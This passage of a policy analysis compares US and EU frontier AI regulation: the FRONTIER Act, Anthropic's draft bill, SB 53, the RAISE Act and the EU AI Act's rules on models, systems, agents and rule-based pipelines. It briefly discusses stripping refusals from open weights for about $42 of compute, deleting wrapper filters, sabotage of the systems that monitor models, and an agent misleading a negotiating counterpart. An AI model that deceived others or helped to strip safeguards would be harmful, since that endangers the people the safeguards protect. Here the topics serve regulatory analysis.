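The numbers are about the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues an order first and defends it later in court, which can set aside a final order only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

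Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft requires the court to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that evaluators could certify themselves and would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The draft would also override state frontier AI laws without letting the Commerce Department set its own standards, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

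Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this reply addresses details but not the central fault.

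The argument for involving a court is that an official could use safety as a pretext to punish a company, which Hashim thinks is what Anthropic fears. Calvin's point about the missing instruction may matter less than it first appears, since the government's petition would have to describe the danger anyway. Requiring a department to build a detailed case and persuade a judge before it acts seems a bigger problem, because that may be too slow if a risk is imminent. A 45-day provisional order with a prompt hearing protects the company with much less delay.

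Both federal proposals would displace state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act's parent draft, as the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but argues that its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but would still let them regulate people and companies that deploy or use AI. States could therefore regulate a bank that uses a model it bought. If a company trained a model and also ran its own chatbot, states could regulate it as a deployer but could not impose those new duties on it as a developer, so it could argue that a state's chatbot rule was really a rule about the model.

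| Law or proposal | What it binds | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, for the model and its derivatives, in use and at release | Use or release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, through the courts |
| SB 53 | The developer, including internal use, weight security and release | Nothing; it relies on disclosure and fines |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer, on much the same lines | Nothing; it relies on disclosure and fines |
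| 2025 export rule (rescinded) | Unpublished weights | Export without a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, including internal use, weight security and release | Development, internal use or release, by the Secretary's order |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer and its models | Release or use, if a court agrees |

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base regulation on the company itself. Under their sample text, a law would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development, regardless of which models they produce.

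They also argue that a duty to test models would miss dangers that aren't tied to a particular model. For example, a foreign government might steal an algorithm that makes training far more efficient, or an employee might sabotage the systems a developer uses to monitor its models.

Other dangers come from combining systems. In one of their examples, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks information on making biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass a test alone, but they might be dangerous together, and only someone looking across the whole company would see this. Dwork and Ilvento proved that the same problem arises with fairness.

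Supporters of regulating developers also want to avoid disputes over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and repackage their models, so a rule requiring a report for each new one must define which changes count. A company could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new capability it has found in anything it is training, storing or running, and report big decisions in between. As a precedent, American law regulates many banks as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators approve individual products, but a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

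One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know this trick from corporate, labour and banking law, where they can treat linked companies as one. An attempt would also be easy to notice because so few firms work at the frontier. This seems right for now.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend little. They reply that the largest companies would still pose distinctive risks and need rules, and that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. But they admit they have no very good answer on how to regulate everybody else. That is a serious gap, because spending, like compute, is only a proxy for capability. If training becomes much cheaper, a $1 billion spending threshold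 will miss capable developers just as a compute threshold will miss capable models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid, with a compute trigger and duties on the company as a whole, and call it a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both fit that description fairly well, but they also use revenue to decide who owes the fuller duties, which creates an odd exemption. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion on a model, uses it only for its own research and has earned almost nothing would fall below the large tier in both texts. It would not have to publish a safety framework or submit summaries of internal-use risks. Those duties exist for models that never reach a customer, yet a company without customers is the most likely to escape them. Anthropic's June framework would cover this laboratory because it applies to companies with high revenue *or* high spending. Carnegie's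 sample trigger would too, since it depends only on spending.

### Getting round the triggers

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates 15 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on them. By the formula above, this training takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Generating the tokens takes another 1.5 × 10²⁵, at two operations per parameter per token. Even if the law counted both, the total would be under a quarter of the threshold.

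Whether this is evasion depends on what the small model can do. If it has lost the dangerous abilities, it poses less risk and the law has no reason to cover it. But small models can be surprisingly capable. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the mini models are unlikely to cross the 10²⁶ threshold.

New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). That clause would have covered the 100-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $12.5 million to train with the chips from the earlier estimate at $2 per chip-hour. The final Act follows California's law on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute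 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and California's law has no distillation clause.

The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only through emergency orders. An emergency order against a model also applies to any model developed afterwards and trained substantially on the blocked model's outputs. The clause doesn't cover a model distilled before the order, and if that model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the Secretary may not be able to name it separately.

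A developer can also stay below the threshold by building on earlier work. Ansari cites a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies several ways to do this, including fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a trained model. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count the original training run together with any later training by the developer. If a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

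If better methods make training more efficient, no addition rule helps, and the threshold has to come down. California's Department of Technology can recommend raising or lowering it, but the legislature would have to enact the change. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could only raise the threshold. The bill requires officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting it, which is strange because those advances are the best reason to lower it.

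Fine-tuning by another firm is harder to deal with. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass its threshold. A firm that downloads published weights and trains the refusals away with a thousandth of that compute seems to be outside the law. The law still covers the original developer, who may never hear about the change. New York's governor recognised this difficulty in her memo on signing the RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer that reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of its knowledge in the report.

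An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the blocked model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

Regulators could impose duties directly on the downstream firm, as the EU does for some modifications. Ansari summarises a paper by Williams and colleagues that recommends starting with voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers. This makes sense for a small company that adapts a model for customer service, but it does little about a firm that removes safeguards on purpose, because that firm will ignore the guidance. The best chance to limit that risk comes before publication, when the original developer can still test how the model behaves with its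 refusals removed. The FRONTIER Act helps a little by giving the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that first sells access to a model and later publishes it may have to file a second report with a new risk assessment.

More computation at run time does not set off any of the compute triggers. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations makes up for a hundredfold shortfall in training compute through repeated attempts and longer reasoning. The FRONTIER Act can require a new report when a developer significantly changes how it deploys a model, such as by adding a feature, but only if the model is already above the threshold. The bill's spending test does not capture run-time computation either, because it counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation but not the cost of running models for customers.

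Ansari focuses on the cloud companies that supply the computation. Egan and Heim have proposed that these companies check the identity of customers who train advanced models, as banks check theirs. The same companies also run trained models, so they could in principle watch for unusually heavy use. But a training run is one long job for a known customer, whereas run-time requests are small, numerous and often automated. Monitoring them also means looking at what people ask. Of the twenty run-time controls that Ansari rated, fifteen have technical components already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a state with strong technical capabilities that runs the model itself.

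Drafters have best anticipated evasion by splitting a company into affiliates. If a developer with $600 million in revenue splits into three firms with $200 million each, California counts their combined revenue. Ball's own draft statute similarly applies to developers with at least 25 million monthly users, counted across companies under common control.

California defines an affiliate by direct or indirect control. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but it is worth fixing because a company could exploit it.

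Both texts also add up money across affiliates but don't clearly do the same for compute. One affiliate could train a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and pass it to another, which adds 6 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but neither company has used 10²⁶ itself, and SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used". A court might well treat the two as one developer, but a provision that counted affiliates' compute together would settle the question.

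## When does the EU AI Act regulate a model, and when the system built on it?

American frontier AI laws put nearly all their duties on the company that trains a model. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one set of duties for companies that supply general-purpose models and another for companies that supply AI systems. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model must meet both sets.

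*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains that lawmakers first built the Act around systems and their uses. Lawmakers added parallel rules for large general-purpose models later, when these models became prominent during the negotiations.

### Two layers of duties

The Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's. It covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different systems.

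Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, helps to distinguish models from systems. Sun and colleagues quote its description of models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

A bank's credit model just predicts defaults, so it isn't a general-purpose model and the Act covers it only as part of a system. The language model behind a chatbot comes under the model rules once its developer supplies it in the EU. The system rules also apply once somebody adds an interface and offers the result to users.

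| | General-purpose AI models | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a product in | Generality, with training compute as a proxy | Mostly the use: banned, high-risk, or subject to disclosure rules |
| Who has the main duties | The model's provider | The system's provider, with some duties for deployers |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | February 2025 for most bans; December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems |
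| Who enforces them | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Mostly national authorities |

In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The most demanding system rules are therefore not yet in force, although the model rules are.

### Which models count

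The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough numerical test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, puts that data at about 17 trillion tokens.

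The 10²³ figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10²³ can be. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy but argues that nobody could write a usable list of the tasks a general-purpose model must perform. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

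Providers of these models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence and doesn't charge for the model.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption does not apply to models in this category. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Unlike California, the AI Office counts a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt.

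A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model safe enough to leave the category, but the provider can count them towards its duty to reduce risk. Disregarding safeguards when classifying a model makes sense if its weights might leak, because anyone who obtains the weights can often remove or bypass the safeguards.

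The rules on counting compute also cover some distillation. The small model in the earlier example took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. But the guidelines also count the compute used to generate non-public training data, which brings the total to 2.4 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

The developer could avoid this by publishing all the tokens that the larger model generated. The guidelines don't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. The developer's total would therefore fall back to 9 × 10²⁴, even though the model would be the same. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count in either case.

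### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission treats a large pretraining run and everything the provider later develops from it as one model, rather than treating each file of weights as a separate model. A company that keeps fine-tuning its own model therefore still has the same model and the same duties.

When another firm modifies a model, the Commission treats that firm as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

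The earlier model with 500 billion parameters needed 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, a third of which is 3.5 × 10²⁵. The token counts below are invented, and the costs assume the same chips as before at $2 per chip-hour.

| What the other firm does | Training compute | Share of the original | Rough cost of the compute | Above a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains it on 12 trillion more tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 34% | $50 million | Yes |
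| Trains it on 1 trillion tokens of medical text | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3% | $4.2 million | No |
| Trains its refusals away with 10 million tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00003% | $42 | No |
| Adds a new prompt, tools and a harness | 0 | 0% | $0 | No |

The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

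The third row is the most worrying. A firm could spend $42 on compute to remove a model's refusals, and this might change the model's risk more than training it on a trillion tokens of medical text would. Since the one-third threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat this firm as a provider for significantly changing the systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more rigidly, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the threshold. A small firm reading that would reasonably conclude that the rule requires nothing of it.

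The best defence of the rule is that the original provider already has a duty to assess systemic risk. One of the Commission's reasons for the threshold is that this provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification large enough to cross it would change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee smaller modifications, including a $42 attack on the model's refusals, and deal with them in its own risk assessment. The argument works for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but a provider whose model took 9 × 10²⁴ normally has no such duty. If another firm then strips out that model's refusals, neither company has to assess the systemic risk.

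A firm that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it has to use a fallback limit. If the original model has systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For the model in the table, this is about a tenth of the limit that would apply if the firm knew the real figure, so a developer that keeps its training compute secret makes the rule stricter for its customers.

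Firms that do become providers usually have lighter duties than the original developer, because they only have to document the modification and the data they used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on all the risk duties.

The fourth row shows a limit of any rule based on training compute. A firm that wrote a harness as effective as the one around GPT-6 Astra would not become the model's provider. If it sold the result, it would be a system provider. Unless the use is banned or high-risk, the Act would then require it to do little more than tell people they are dealing with an AI and mark generated content.

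### How Article 25 turns a customer into a provider

Article 25, on high-risk systems, has nothing to do with compute. A customer, distributor or other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it

- puts its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market,
- substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

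Suppose a bank buys a general office assistant and prompts it to assess loan applicants. Assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. The firm that spent $4.2 million on medical training would not become the model's provider. Both results are defensible, because the bank has created a new risk to applicants and the medical firm may not have made the model any more dangerous.

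The bank now has the difficult task of proving things about a product it didn't build. Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Authorities will be able to fine a supplier that doesn't.

A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair if the supplier turns such customers away. But if it sells to the bank knowing what the bank plans to do, it can use one sentence in the contract to leave the checks to the bank, which knows the least about the model. The bank would still get some help, since the model's provider must supply documentation to firms that build on it, and another part of Article 25 requires a written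 agreement between a high-risk provider and its suppliers. All of this will apply to the bank only from December 2027.

A firm can also take on a provider's duties for a model it has never modified. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, but a customer sells a product containing the model there anyway, the Commission treats the customer as the model's provider. The customer must then summarise training content that it may never have seen, which gives it a strong reason to choose another model.

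### One regulator for the model and the product

Before the 2026 amendments, the AI Office could supervise a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same provider had developed both. If a company trained a model in one subsidiary and sold a chatbot built on it through another, a national authority would have supervised the chatbot. The European Parliament and Council extended the AI Office's exclusive competence to cases where the two providers belong to the same "undertaking", roughly the same company group. California's law and the FRONTIER Act lack such group-wide wording for training compute.

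The AI Office now also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who trained the model. It can inspect premises, order a company to give access to a system and explain it, and impose fines. The Commission is also responsible for any outside assessment that a high-risk system under the Office's supervision needs before sale.

Having one regulator for both the model and the system matters because much of a product's safety can depend on the software around the model. If a developer builds a chatbot on its own model and tells the AI Office that a filter controls a dangerous capability, the office can check that filter in the chatbot. If an unrelated start-up builds a chatbot on the same model, the AI Office still supervises the model, but a national authority supervises the chatbot. If the start-up switches the filter off, the two regulators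 will need to share information to understand the whole problem.

Other authorities still supervise several kinds of system even when one group makes both the model and the system. These include systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and certain systems that banks, police forces and border agencies provide. This is because these sectors often have their own supervisors who know the setting, though they will usually know less about the model.

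### The ban on "nudification" systems

The newest part of the Act regulates AI systems without prohibiting what their models are able to do. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

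Almost any good image generator could produce such material, so a ban on the capability would remove ordinary image tools from the market. Recital 12 of the amending regulation says that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capabilities of their systems. A provider breaks the rule in only two situations:

- The material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, which users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

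A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system in order to make the material. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for advertisements is not liable for the missing safeguards, and generating the material by accident doesn't break the rule.

Recital 12 lists safeguards from every part of the pipeline. If the provider publishes the weights, the effect varies greatly from one safeguard to another.

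| Where the safeguard sits | Examples in recital 12 | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training and weights | Data cleaning, refusal training | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Wrapper logic | Safe prompt design, guardrails on prompts, content filters, output controls | Remains only if the user installs it and leaves it on |
| Oversight of use | Usage restrictions, abuse detection, a way to report material | Licence terms remain, but the provider can't see how people use the model |

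A provider can choose any mix of safeguards, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users try foreseeable tricks to get around them. Whether a filter is a trained network or a list of banned words makes no legal difference if it works equally well, though it would under the definitions that Sun and colleagues propose.

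The ban also covers a case the Yuyao judgment left unclear, where an operator adds nothing to a permissive model. If that operator sold an image app in the EU and users could easily make the banned material with it, the lack of safeguards would itself break the ban.

It is still uncertain which safeguards are adequate. The regulation requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but recital 12 also accepts measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and there is no minimum success rate. If a filter stops 95 percent of the banned images, a determined user may need only a few dozen attempts to get one. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

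### What the ban implies for open weights

The ban covers systems, and under recital 97 a file of weights with no interface is not yet a system. On a literal reading, a developer who uploads only an image model's weights does not break the ban, but a firm that downloads them and adds a web page for users must supply the safeguards. The drafters do seem to have had open releases in mind, though, because recital 12 mentions them in its discussion of how providers should respond to misuse. Many releases also include code for running the model, and it isn't clear how much code turns a model into a system.

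If an open release does count as a system, a filter in the wrapper would probably not be enough on its own, because deleting the line of code that calls it is hardly a "significant technical modification". The provider would need to build safeguards into the weights, for example by removing sexual images from the training data or training the model to refuse.

Retraining is harder to classify. If training away a model's refusals counts as a significant modification, the provider has done enough once the published model refuses reliably. If it doesn't count, because the training is cheap and instructions are easy to find, refusal training is also inadequate and the provider must rely mainly on data cleaning. Even that may not be enough if others can fine-tune the model on the removed images. The regulation doesn't define "significant modification", and the draft guidelines would be a good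 place to define it.

Under Recital 12, providers should also correct observed or reported misuse, but only by measures that are reasonable given how they released the system. A company that hosts its own image generator can change the filter the same day. If it has published the weights, it can release a safer version, but the old copies remain in use. The duty to correct problems is therefore weakest for releases that nobody can recall, which is a reason for stricter testing before release.

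Some people who misuse published weights will also be outside the ban. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so criminal law would have to deal with a man who makes such images of a neighbour on his own computer. The ban does apply to someone who removes a model's safeguards and offers the result as a commercial app. It can probably do the most good there, because one app can serve thousands of such users.

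Safeguards can make an image app lawful under the ban, but they can't take a model out of the systemic-risk category under the systemic-risk rules. This difference suits the risks fairly well. An app that reliably refuses to make these images prevents most of the harm from that app, whereas a filter on a company's server can't stop someone from using a stolen model to help with a cyberattack.

### Do agents fit either layer?

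An AI agent plans its own steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. Meyers and colleagues argue that agents fit badly into both layers of the Act. An agent is a finished system, but the high-risk rules assume that a system has a fairly stable use. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then rank job applicants, so the rules that apply to it could change from task to task. A provider that prepared for every possible task would have to meet the high-risk standard even for booking flights.

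The requirement that high-risk systems be accurate is also hard to apply to some systems. Testers can check a system that reads X-rays by comparing its results with correct answers. But a negotiation may have no correct answer, and an agent negotiating on someone's behalf might do better for its user by misleading the other side.

Training compute is a weak indicator of how dangerous a particular agent is, so the model rules don't solve the problem. Much of the risk depends on the goals, tools and permissions the deployer chooses for the agent, but the Act places most duties on providers. The Act mentions "general-purpose AI systems", but few of its provisions use the category.

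Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI services, were among the CERRE members that supported the project, although the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents. In its argument about agents, the paper points to a gap in the rules, which doesn't obviously serve the two companies' interests.

Sun and colleagues offer a partial reply, arguing that agents "clearly qualify as AI systems" because they combine models with memory, planning modules, tools and an interface. The 2026 amendments also treat agents as AI systems. A new annex lists types of AI system so that authorities can say which ones an outside assessment body is competent to check, and it puts agentic AI in a category for emerging technologies. This settles that an agent is a system, which Meyers and colleagues already accept. Their complaint is about which duties apply, and the new category adds no duties.

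Article 25 covers some changes of task, but awkwardly. If a company tells its general office agent to rank job applicants, it has arguably changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one and become its provider. An employee can make that change with a one-sentence instruction, whereas a similar change to older software usually took a development project, which left time to get legal advice.

Meyers and colleagues would rely more on monitoring after release, incident reports and a duty on every company in the chain to share information. That would help authorities learn from unexpected failures, but it would come too late for the first person an agent harms. Regulating the agent's permissions would be a more direct remedy. A provider could ship the agent with its ability to rank job applicants switched off, and a company that wanted to use that ability would have to switch it on and accept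 the high-risk duties. This would fix the point at which those duties begin, even if the system keeps changing, but it would work only if the agent could reliably recognise the task.

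## How does the EU AI Act treat pipelines that combine learned models with hand-written rules?

Much of the software that makes decisions about people combines a learned score with hand-written cutoffs, exclusions and lookup tables. The EU AI Act covers such a pipeline only if it counts as an AI system, and imposes its heavier duties only if the system is also high-risk.

### The inference test

The key word in the Act's definition of an AI system is "infers". Recital 12 excludes software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A lender whose only software is a rule that refuses everyone with under six months in a job therefore has no AI system under the Act.

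The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based approaches. In the second kind, experts encode facts and rules, and the program reasons from them. The guidelines' examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which drew conclusions about a patient's symptoms from knowledge that doctors had supplied. So software can be an AI system even if people wrote every rule in it.

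This fits poorly with recital 12. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to ask whether the program just carries out an instruction, as a single cutoff does, or combines rules to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down for that case, as a diagnostic program with 500 interlocking rules does. Lawyers could argue either way about a lender's rulebook with 40 rules and a few exceptions.

The Commission also excludes some software that infers only in a narrow way. Its guidelines and a summary in Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025) give these examples:

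- systems that improve, speed up or approximate traditional optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression
- basic data processing, such as spreadsheets, dashboards and databases
- classical problem-solving programs, such as a chess program that only searches ahead through possible moves
- simple predictions, such as a forecast based on an average

The mention of logistic regression matters to banks because they commonly use it to build credit scorecards. The method learns from past borrowers how much weight to give each fact, then adds up an applicant's weighted facts and converts the total into a probability of default. These scorecards seem more likely to fall inside the Act than outside it. Logistic regression is a form of supervised learning, which the guidelines put among the techniques that count, and the exclusion is for systems that help with optimisation, whereas scorecards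 are used to judge people. The Act also lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Still, the wording leaves room for a bank to argue that its scorecard is excluded. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) warns that deciding whether a tool "infers" will be complex in practice.

### Rules taken from a trained model

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans, and an analyst notices that the model nearly always rejects applicants whose debts exceed 45 percent of their income. The analyst adds this to the lending software as a rule and deletes the model, so the software now only executes a line of code.

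If a bank's system applies a rule that a model found in data, it is probably still an AI system. The European Commission divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and accepts that a feature in the definition may be present in only one of them. It applies the phrase "infers, how to generate outputs" to the building phase. The model found the bank's rule in that phase, so the rule was not defined "solely" by natural persons.

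The argument gets weaker as the analyst contributes more. She might round the model's figure, add an exception for students and drop a condition she finds unfair. If any contribution from a model were enough, the Act would also cover a loan committee that chose its debt limit after reading a statistical study of past defaults. That can't be what recital 12 means, but it is hard to say where the line falls between the two cases.

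A committee that sets a 45 percent threshold from experience refuses the same people as the bank with the extracted rule, but the Act does not cover the committee's software. An inspector could not tell the two apart from the code alone and would need the development records, which the bank has a reason not to keep.

Learned rules arguably should be treated differently, because a pattern in old data can carry a bias that nobody chose or noticed. The Act's data requirements reflect this concern. Under the text as amended by the European Parliament and Council, high-risk systems that use trained models must meet quality standards for their training, validation and testing data, while those built without training must meet them only for testing data. This distinction also confirms that lawmakers expected some high-risk systems to contain no trained model. However, committees have biases too,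 and the Act offers no protection to the applicants they refuse.

When a pipeline contains a learned model, its hand-written parts also fall under the Act. The Commission counts code, instructions and programs among the components of an AI system. The hand-written cutoffs and job rule in the earlier loan example are therefore part of the bank's AI system, even though the Act would not cover them on their own.

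### High-risk status follows the intended use

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers certain safety-related AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and gas appliances. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice (together with elections). The Commission can amend the list, but even a very harmful use is not high-risk under Annex III unless it is listed.

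On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of both routes for consultation. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the "only relevant determinant" under Annex III is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. A pipeline for judging loan applicants is therefore high-risk whether its score comes from a neural network or an expert system, regardless of how much it relies on hand-written rules.

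Human involvement doesn't change this either, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The bank with the clicking clerk and the bank whose officers overturn wrong refusals are both using high-risk systems. The Act requires human oversight of such systems, and the second bank's officers help it comply in a way that the first bank's clerk probably doesn't.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. The European Commission adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. For example, a system is high-risk if its terms forbid use in hiring decisions but its advertisement shows a recruiter using it to rank CVs.

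The draft is even stricter with general-purpose assistants. If a provider presents its assistant as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out the listed uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Providers therefore have a strong reason to write exclusions into all their materials, which is easy, but less reason to stop customers from ignoring them.

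Credit scoring is on the high-risk list only if it evaluates natural persons, so a tool that assesses companies isn't covered, even when it also assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan. Sole traders count as natural persons, but the Commission says a tool isn't evaluating a natural person if it scores the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone. For someone who runs a bakery by herself, that data may describe most of her income, and being refused a business loan affects her household in the same way as being refused a personal one.

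### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk class only if the system is intended for one of four limited kinds of task. The examples come from the Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
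| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging errors in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking officials' completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new outcome |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions an official may need | Recommending a result in the particular case |

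Meeting one of the four conditions is enough, and the provider doesn't have to show separately that the risk is low. But the European Commission would interpret all four narrowly, on the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In one of its examples, software that scans visa files, converts them to text, puts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates can be exempt. If the software also labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", it can't be exempt, because the label may determine what the visa officer reads.

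The exemption for detecting patterns gives software the largest role. Software may compare a completed human decision with earlier ones, and its findings may lead someone to change the decision. But a person must first review the case properly, examining both the software's result and the material behind the original decision.

Human involvement can therefore help a provider indirectly, since the law firm Freshfields notes that it may support an argument that a system has only a limited or preparatory function. That argument depends on how much of the judgement the person makes. It is stronger when an officer receives a list of relevant laws and still has to assess the case than when the system's output is already an assessment, such as "refuse".

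None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. A model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay does this, so a bank can't exempt it by calling the score preparatory.

The bar on exempting software that profiles people depends on what the software does with personal data, not on whom the final decision affects. Customs software that assesses the risk of a shipment from its route, packaging and payment method doesn't profile anyone. Software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions might qualify for the exemption for detecting decision-making patterns, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, even though they aren't the job applicants.

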